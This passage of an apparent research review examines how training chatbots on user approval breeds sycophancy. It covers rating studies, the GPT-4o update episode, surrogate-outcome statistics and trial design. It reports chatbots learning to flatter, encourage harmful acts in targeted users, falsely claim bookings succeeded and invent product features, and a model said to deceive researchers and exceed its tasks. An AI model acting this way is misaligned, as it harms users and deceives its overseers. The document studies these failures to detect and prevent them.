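The raters' tastes and the harm done by each point of flattery are the same in both columns. But flattery accounts for half the variation in ratings in the first column and four-fifths in the second, so a high rating after training mostly reflects flattery. If both qualities follow bell curves, then before training a reply rated 2 points above average is 0.5 points better than average for the user, and after training it is 0.4 points worse.

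The example assumes that helpfulness and flattery are unrelated and that each extra point of flattery does equal harm, though real flattery may be harmless in small doses. The example also assumes that training widens the spread of flattery but not of helpfulness. That is plausible if a model can easily produce more praise but can't easily learn more about the user's problem.

Training may also raise the average amount of flattery without changing its spread. If every reply gained 2 points of flattery, ratings would rise by 2 and welfare would fall by 1, but the correlation would still be +0.32, so a developer who checked only the correlation would miss the fall in welfare.

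### How much human feedback rewards agreement

Whether training increases flattery depends on which replies score highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard mathematical description of training with a preference model:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose that before training, a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief in 20 percent of its replies. If every agreeing reply scores 0.5 points more than every correction and β is 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, which raises the rate of agreement to about 40 percent. If corrections score 0.5 points more instead, the rate falls to about 8 percent.

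Scores vary both among replies that correct the user and among replies that agree. Even if corrections score higher on average, strong training can favour agreement when a few agreeing replies get exceptionally high scores.

Shapira and colleagues tested public preference models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's answer. For each question, they collected 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions. When they picked the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. In Sharma and colleagues' test of a preference model, such selection hardly changed the share of disempowering replies, possibly because similar opposite effects cancelled out.

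Researchers at Meta looked for the same tendency in human choices (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*). They used an AI judge to score how far replies in three public datasets agreed with the user. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival in 28.4 percent of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8 percent, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 10.6 points in the Anthropic dataset and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right, which is good evidence against the idea that people reward flattery everywhere.

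But Arena voters did seem to reward agreement in conversations like Maya's. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the judge considered invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in the Arena data, compared with 3.4 in Anthropic's and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people reward agreement more when they rate replies to their own messages. The Arena result fits that idea, although the datasets also differ in topics and instructions. If they are right, a thumbs up from Maya is a riskier training signal than a stranger's rating, even though Maya knows more about her situation.

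### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what could happen if a developer trained a chatbot directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. AI models played the users and gave the ratings. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, to write more replies like those the simulated users approved of, then repeated the cycle with new conversations.

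In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip and got an error message that the user couldn't see. It learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapy users susceptible in this way. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while still giving the others appropriate advice. Someone who read a small random sample of conversations could easily miss the change, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal it either.

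Two attempts to prevent the problem had limited success. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to reduce harmful therapy replies, even when it made up 75 percent of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. But in the booking setting, the chatbot trained on the filtered data stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

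These results come from small, old models and from simulated users that the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. They show that a developer could unintentionally create a chatbot that harms a few people and is pleasant to everyone else, but they don't show how many real users would reward harmful replies.

More recent models also respond differently to different users, though the evidence is about agreement rather than deliberate targeting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message designed to invite inappropriate agreement. Adding the profile raised the rate of such agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. People who rate a chatbot that knows nothing about them may therefore see less inappropriate agreement than its regular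 users do.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

One possible remedy is to let people find out what happened before they rate the chatbot. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried this with a shopping assistant. Customers needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see which products had it. The researchers scored the result as follows:

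- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scored −1.
- Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

When researchers trained a chatbot on ratings that simulated customers gave at the end of a chat, satisfaction rose, but the customers' average result fell below 0, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

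In the alternative setup, the simulated customer rated the chatbot only after making a decision and learning whether the product met the requirement. The chatbot gained nothing from exaggerating, because its claims couldn't change whether the television was 8K. Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect simulation of the consequences can help if the chatbot's claims don't influence it.

They then tested both kinds of training with 200 people, who rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

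| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Result of the purchase decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (purchases returned) | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have thought the chatbots were about equally good. Immediate ratings correlated with results for the chatbot trained on ratings given after the outcome. They had no detectable correlation with results for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, even though the same kind of people answered the same question about both. But with about 100 people per chatbot, the study could have missed a weak correlation.

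This is stronger evidence than a simulation alone, because real people made the decisions and gave the ratings. But the products were imaginary, the chatbots' answers were written in advance, and people gave the "later" rating in the same session. It is also much easier to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution than how Maya's sister will react to months of silence. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such complicated consequences would need a more adaptive method.

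### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o update caused a similar problem in a product with about 500 million weekly users. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new uses of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward. OpenAI later concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

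Before the release, the model did well on most offline evaluations, which use prepared material instead of real users. The A/B test also looked favourable. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test that measured it. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

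OpenAI began the release on Thursday, 24 April, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

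The A/B test had real users and random assignment, but it failed because OpenAI recorded approval and usage, not harm. People may well have liked the new version, as the test indicated. A larger test with the same measures would only have estimated its popularity more precisely.

Usage is especially hard to interpret. Maya might open ChatGPT more often because it helps her, or because she has stopped calling her sister. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that companies' revenue and retention targets reward continued use even when people would be better off with less. An A/B test that records only users' own behaviour can also miss harm to others, such as Maya's sister.

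The episode is evidence that measures of approval can miss behaviour that a company considers unsafe. It doesn't show how much harm the update did. OpenAI withdrew the update because of what the model was writing, and its account gives no estimate of how many users were worse off.

### Other training signals

Developers train chatbots on more than approval. OpenAI also rewards answers for being correct, safe and consistent with its Model Spec, a set of written principles. User feedback is useful too. According to OpenAI, a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, and the company now tests models on past conversations in which users reported factual errors. One of its August 2026 models made roughly 60 percent fewer factual errors on these conversations than an earlier model. Such feedback works best for faults that users can notice.

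Additional signals can, in principle, solve the problem in the worked example. If a developer could measure flattery perfectly and subtract it from the rating, only helpfulness would remain, and its correlation with welfare would be +0.71 even after flattery's standard deviation had grown to 2.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the earlier case, where agreeing replies scored 0.5 points more than corrections, a penalty of 0.5 would keep agreement at 20 percent. But agreement is hard to detect reliably because a chatbot can endorse a belief through what it leaves out. A model might learn forms of flattery that the detector misses, much as the filtered booking chatbot learned a less obvious way to avoid bad ratings.

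Written principles can also reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into grading instructions. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was wrong. They then trained a small model with an AI judge that followed such instructions. The small model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test replies when the instructions emphasized the chosen values, and in 36.9 percent when they emphasized the opposite values.

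That difference is modest, and the researchers deliberately picked 20 values that seemed likely to produce it. Another 20 values, picked at random, had effects in both directions. So written principles don't necessarily encourage flattery, but a developer can't assume they prevent it. GPT-4o's training already included other signals, and the update still went wrong because their combined weight had shifted.

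Anderson and colleagues go further and propose rewarding later outcomes, such as less regret or progress toward a person's goals. They suggest that companies offer at least one optional mode trained this way. This is difficult partly because a company can collect a rating after every reply but rarely learns whether its chatbot's advice helped a month later. By then, it is also hard to tell which of many replies made the difference.

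### What OpenAI tests now

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in how it uses feedback, to long-term satisfaction. Considering long-term satisfaction could help where people come to regret advice, though someone can also be satisfied with a false belief for months.

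In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had reduced sycophancy in GPT-5. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI used A/B testing to estimate how often the model gave undesired replies in sensitive conversations. This improves on the GPT-4o test by using the same strong design to measure something closer to harm.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on models released in August, describes tests in which AI models play users in long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated user responds to what the chatbot writes, so problems can build up as they might in real use. In the self-harm conversations, 9.9 percent of the replies from GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's safety rules, up from 3.3 percent for the model it replaced. OpenAI deliberately made these conversations difficult, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use.

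Yet OpenAI's experiments with real users found no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. The company released the model and said it would investigate why the results differed. The simulations may have exaggerated the problem, or the live experiments may have included too few serious conversations to detect it. Neither kind of test measures how users fare after receiving the replies.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes new tests that a model must pass before OpenAI's staff can use it widely. OpenAI introduced them mainly because Astra can act on its own and find security flaws. The company also reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of emotional reliance among teenagers.

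Later that month, OpenAI withheld a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI is therefore willing to hold back a model because of how it behaves. But developers have every reason to dislike a model that lies to them, so the decision is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would also hold back a model for a fault that users enjoyed.

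## Which study designs would predict harm better?

None of these release tests follows people after a conversation ends. Researchers have tried or proposed several ways to assess later effects. These range in cost from adding one question to a rating study to studying tens of thousands of people.

### Asking raters about the long term

Raters can judge how a reply would affect someone over several months, as well as how good it seems now. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked for both judgments from 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and personal trainers. Each rater read two Reddit posts by people struggling with self-discipline. Each post had four unlabelled replies: two popular Reddit comments, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-5. Raters ranked the replies by overall quality, then imagined the person following each piece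 of advice for a few months and ranked the replies again by lasting benefit.

The AI replies beat the Reddit comments in both rankings, by more in the second. GPT-4o and GPT-5 ranked about equally overall, and GPT-4o's lead on long-term benefit could be due to chance. In a second experiment, 49 raters compared four edited replies. Overall, they most often preferred a human comment revised by an AI, but for long-term benefit they most often preferred an AI reply revised by an AI. With so few raters, this reversal is only suggestive.

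These questions cost very little to ask. Raters in the first experiment earned $8 an hour and took a median of about 21 minutes, so total wages were roughly $450.

Some of the same researchers found a clearer difference between the two kinds of judgment in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026). Three leading models gave a reassuring, supportive reply to at least 91 percent of requests for advice, while 46 percent of popular human replies took that approach. The researchers then trained a small model to comfort, challenge or give practical help depending on the situation. In a blind test, 159 people with experience of giving advice ranked its replies against those of the original model and two other trained versions, once by what the person asking would want now and once by what would help that person make progress "even if it is less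 comforting".

The new model beat the original in 49.5 percent of comparisons on immediate preference and 56.3 percent on longer-term help, a gap of 6.8 points (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 11.0). A study that asked only about immediate preference would have found almost no difference between the two models.

But the same people rated the new model's replies 0.21 points more harmful on a 7-point scale, although the AI judges had predicted less harm. A question about long-term benefit therefore can't replace a question about harm. Raters may have thought that a blunt reply would help most people and hurt a few.

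The second ranking doesn't always add much. In an earlier experiment with 178 raters, models trained to imitate Reddit advice lost to the original model about three-quarters of the time on both rankings. Much of their advice was cynical or encouraged people to avoid their problems, and raters apparently didn't expect it to help either now or later.

These answers are all predictions, and neither study followed the people who wrote the posts, so nobody knows whether the raters were right. The phrase "even if it is less comforting" could also have influenced the answers by suggesting that the less comforting reply may be better. A rater who believes in tough love would predict that challenging Maya about her sister helps her, whether or not it does.

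### Asking users again after they have acted

Users can also rate a conversation again after trying the advice. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that collects both ratings in everyday use. If someone asks ChatGPT where to go on holiday, the extension asks for a rating soon afterwards. When a related email arrives, such as a booking confirmation, it shows the user the old conversation and asks for a new rating.

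Eight people used the extension for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Most of the ratings that changed were worse the second time.

| Rating | Times it rose | Times it fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

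All 15 changes in the harm ratings were increases. If the changes were independent and equally likely to go either way, all 15 would go the same way only about once in 16,000 times. The published p-value of 0.083 is much weaker, probably because the increases came from just a few of the eight people. Only the change in trust passed the usual threshold, and with five independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about one time in five.

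The interviews are more informative about why people changed their minds. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and one of them pointed out that the policy no longer existed. This embarrassment came after the first rating, so neither the participant at that point nor anyone reading the original transcript could have known about it.

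A second rating will still miss any mistake the user hasn't discovered. It can also be too harsh, because people who know how something turned out may overestimate how foreseeable it was. Later ratings work best when the outcome is clear, as the shopping experiment suggested.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues' extension would also rarely have caught a case like Maya's. Homework accounted for 69 percent of the conversations it captured, and family quarrels seldom leave a record such as a confirmation email. Sending users a question a week later might work better, but asking can also change the result. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them more wary of the chatbot's habit of affirming them.

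### Linking conversations to sleep, behaviour and health records

People don't always know or say how they are doing. Morrin (2026) argues in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that a transcript can't reveal a person's mental state, because people in very different states can write similar things. Two users might both tell a chatbot that their neighbours are watching them. One might be calm and open to other explanations, while the other is agitated, certain and unable to sleep. Psychiatrists also know that some of their highest-risk patients say the least, and that some patients whose speech is hard to follow are no danger to anyone.

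Morrin proposes assessing the user as well as the conversation. After a short chat, researchers could ask users how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to continue. They could then record how users sleep that night and what they do afterwards. Repeating the questions during longer conversations would show when certainty starts to rise, which researchers could not learn from a single rating of the final reply.

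The second part of the proposal covers severe crises. Clinicians would report episodes they suspect a chatbot contributed to, and patients could agree to donate their transcripts. Researchers would ideally link these to health records showing hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. The proposal is a research agenda and has no results yet.

Besides reports of crises, researchers need transcripts from users who didn't get worse and a rough count of all users. Suppose a chatbot endorsed a strange belief in 60 percent of the transcripts donated by people who later went to hospital. That would suggest a link to harm if the figure were 5 percent among similar users who stayed well, but not if it were also 60 percent.

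Linked records would still have the same weakness as other field data, since people who are becoming ill may talk to chatbots differently. People who donate their data may also be unusual. Most people in the Hungarian study never handed over their social media data, and someone in a psychotic episode may be even less able or willing to do so. Linkage would be most useful alongside random assignment, because researchers could use health records to find out what happened to participants without relying on survey answers.

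### When can a quick measure replace a slow one?

Following people for months is expensive, so researchers would still like to know which early measures they can rely on. Medical statisticians have studied this question for decades. In 1989, Prentice defined a valid surrogate as one for which, in effect, a test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, the main condition is that the surrogate captures all of the treatment's effect on the outcome. In symbols,

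P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

The condition holds if, once we know someone's surrogate score, also knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict their outcome. For a chatbot, the treatment might be a flattering version, the surrogate a rating on the first day, and the outcome loneliness three months later. Suppose two similar groups of users give the same ratings, one to a flattering version and the other to a challenging one. If the flattered group ends up lonelier, the condition fails, because flattery affects people in some way that the rating doesn't capture.

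Even when a surrogate correlates with an outcome, improving the surrogate may not improve the outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug for irregular heart rhythms, which are associated with death from heart disease. The drug reduced the irregular rhythms and was approved, but later trials found that it increased deaths from heart disease. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

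The same thing could happen with a chatbot. Suppose that each extra rating point a chatbot earns, by helping people more, lowers their loneliness by 2 points. A new version raises the average rating by 1 point, but also leads people to call their friends less, which makes them 3 points lonelier. Then

total effect = effect through the rating + effect by other routes = −2 + 3 = +1.

The rating improves while users become lonelier. If the other routes added only 0.1 points, the rating would predict the direction of the effect correctly, though its size would still be slightly off.

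A surrogate can also fail because something else affects both it and the outcome. Cheerful people may give higher ratings and also be less lonely. If that is why ratings track loneliness, making the chatbot more charming would raise its ratings without making anyone less lonely. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such common causes leads researchers to overestimate long-term effects.

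Several early measures together may capture more of the effect than one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them as follows:

1. In existing data that include the long-term outcome, fit a model that predicts it from the early measures.
2. In a new trial, collect only the early measures and use the model to predict each person's long-term outcome.
3. Subtract the average prediction in one group from the average in the other.

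The result is reliable if assignment in the new trial is as good as random, the early measures satisfy Prentice's condition, and those measures predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, which raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They fitted an index to data from three other places and applied it to the first six quarters of data from Riverside. It predicted a nine-year gain of 6.1 points, but only 1.1 points when given one quarter of data. The programme's actual effect over the first six quarters was 11.7 points, which would have been too high as a forecast because the benefit faded, much as the appeal of warm chatbots did over a month.

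They could also check Prentice's condition, because they had the long-term data. Among people with similar early results, being in the programme still predicted later employment when the index used three or fewer quarters of data, but not when it used six. The relationship between early and later results differed slightly between Riverside and elsewhere, but the forecast was still good.

Even so, the method might not work for chatbot ratings, because employment in the first 18 months is an early measurement of the outcome itself, whereas a rating doesn't measure loneliness. A loneliness questionnaire after one week would be more like the employment measure, and might predict later loneliness better than any rating.

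Technology companies' experience also supports this. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants agreed that it is often hard to find a better predictor of a long-term outcome than an early measurement of the same outcome, and that effects seldom change direction between short and long experiments. For example, in 95 percent of 200 tests at Netflix, the results after two weeks would have led to the same launch decision as the results after two months.

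The exceptions are more worrying for chatbots, because they often involve the quality of content. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the signals that kept clickbait and similar material out of their feeds. These users were more active than others after one month, but less active after two years. Flattery could be the chatbot equivalent of clickbait, although nobody has shown that it drives users away. These companies also mostly track use and revenue, so their record is little evidence of whether early measures predict harm.

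Sigerson and colleagues also warn that an index can fail when companies apply it to a different kind of change or try to raise it directly. For example, a company that judges success by whether people return after seven days could send a notification every seven days. People would return on schedule, but their return might no longer predict long-term use.

### A validation study for chatbot ratings

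Researchers could test whether ratings predict harm by randomly assigning people to a dozen versions of a chatbot that differ in flattery, warmth and memory. A thirteenth group would have no chatbot, and researchers would record what its members did instead. On the first day, users would rate their conversations, and outside readers would rate the same transcripts for appeal, harm and expected long-term benefit. A week later, users would rate the conversations again and answer questions about loneliness and sleep.

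After three months, the researchers would measure loneliness and sleep again, and find out whether people had made up with anyone they had quarrelled with. In Maya's case, they could ask her sister too, if both agreed. For each pair of versions, they would then compare the difference each rating format had predicted with the difference they observed.

The number of chatbot versions matters as much as the number of people. With only three or four versions, a rating could put them in the right order by luck. Sigerson and colleagues note that an index learned entirely from experiments needs at least as many long-term experiments as it has components, so a single trial of two chatbots could not support an index with five measures.

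The researchers should fit the index to some of the versions and test it on the rest. At least one test version should come from training that rewarded high ratings, because such training can stop ratings from predicting welfare. They could also repeat Athey and colleagues' check by testing whether the version someone used still predicts their loneliness after controlling for their early answers.

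Chance can make a rating seem to predict outcomes when it doesn't. If one version of a chatbot happens to get unusually cheerful users, they will rate it highly and report less loneliness, although the chatbot caused neither. One remedy in Sigerson and colleagues' paper is to split each version's users at random, taking the ratings from one half and the outcomes from the other. Unusually cheerful users in one half then can't affect both measures.

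Such a trial would be large but feasible. It would need about 390 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions, which is about the size of flattery's effect on social satisfaction. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 1,570 people per group, or roughly 20,000 across all 13 groups.

AI models could replace the human raters to save money, but they would add another prediction that could be wrong. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that the AI's answers would have to predict people's early reactions, and those reactions would have to predict the long-term outcome. Researchers would still need human raters at least until they had checked whether the AI's answers predict people's early reactions.

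### The cost of detecting rare harms

A trial with 20,000 people could still miss a severe crisis that affects one user in 1,000. If the rates in two groups of equal size are p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The factor of 7.85 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The required sample size grows quickly as harm becomes rarer, as the table shows.

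| Cases per 1,000 people, first chatbot | Cases per 1,000 people, second chatbot | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,300 |
| 1 | 2 | 23,500 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 431,000 |

To detect a rise from 1 to 2 cases per 1,000, researchers would therefore need about 47,000 people in total, even if nobody dropped out and they identified every case correctly. They would expect about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots would have had about two cases, far too few to compare the versions.

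These rates cover only the length of the trial. If harm rises from 1 to 2 cases per 1,000 people per year, only about a thirteenth of the cases would occur during a four-week trial, so it would need more than 300,000 people in each group.

Paying 47,000 people the $40 base payment that Gebreegziabher and colleagues offered would cost nearly $1.9 million, not including the cost of measurement. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily find that many people. It already runs randomized tests on large numbers of users, but it would need their consent to find out what happened to them outside the app. Linking health records could help most here.

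Researchers could run a smaller trial by measuring a more common warning sign, such as several nights without sleep. But that would be another surrogate, and they would have to show that chatbots causing more sleepless nights also cause more crises. They could also recruit people at high risk. If crisis rates in that group were 10 per 1,000 with one chatbot and 20 per 1,000 with the other, 2,300 people per chatbot would be enough, but the trial would expose the people most likely to be hurt to a possibly harmful chatbot.

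### The ethics of testing suspected harm

Researchers cannot ethically assign people to a chatbot they already know is likely to drive some of them to suicide. Medical researchers usually justify a randomized trial by uncertainty about which treatment is better. There is similar uncertainty about many chatbot features, including some that companies introduce for safety.

Morrin suggests that supervised experiments could compare a chatbot that ends the conversation as soon as someone mentions suicide with one that continues it. Neither policy is clearly safer, even though ending the conversation may look cautious. In psychotherapy, ending treatment early is associated with worse outcomes, and people often improve during a supportive call to a crisis line. This evidence makes the experiment easier to justify, though it doesn't prove that a chatbot's refusal does harm. Morrin suggests that such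 experiments could also compare different levels of sycophancy.

Researchers can also design a trial so that nobody gets a chatbot worse than the one they already use. To study flattery, for example, they could give one group the ordinary chatbot and another group a less flattering version. If the second group does better, the difference measures the harm done by the flattery that was removed. This design can't test an unreleased feature that researchers suspect is dangerous.

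Avoiding trials doesn't necessarily protect people, because a company that releases an untested change exposes far more people to it than a trial would, usually without asking for their consent. Companies should therefore test more carefully, but researchers still have to protect the people in their trials. Participants should know that the chatbot might harm them, be able to leave at any time and have access to clinicians. Researchers should also decide beforehand how many serious incidents would make them stop the trial.

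These protections can make the results less informative. If researchers exclude people with a history of psychosis, the trial can't show whether the chatbot is safe for them. If clinicians step in at the first sign of trouble, participants may do better than ordinary users would. Maya's sister is even harder to protect. She never agreed to take part, but she could lose a relationship because of the chatbot's advice, and her private messages might appear in a transcript Maya donates.

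Monitoring creates privacy risks because people tell chatbots things they may not have told anyone else. Li, Jiang and Liu warn that looking for harmful patterns can become an excuse for unlimited surveillance, and recommend collecting little data and keeping it for a limited time. Morrin proposes separating names from conversations and keeping the linked records in secure research environments.

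A long trial can also delay a product that would help people. Li, Jiang and Liu argue that the evidence should match the role a company offers its chatbot for, so a tool that does one limited task needs less testing than a chatbot that remembers its users and advises them on their personal lives for years. Li, Jiang and Liu would also let companies try reversible safeguards while researchers gather stronger evidence. For example, a company could make its chatbot less flattering now and run the three-month trial afterwards.
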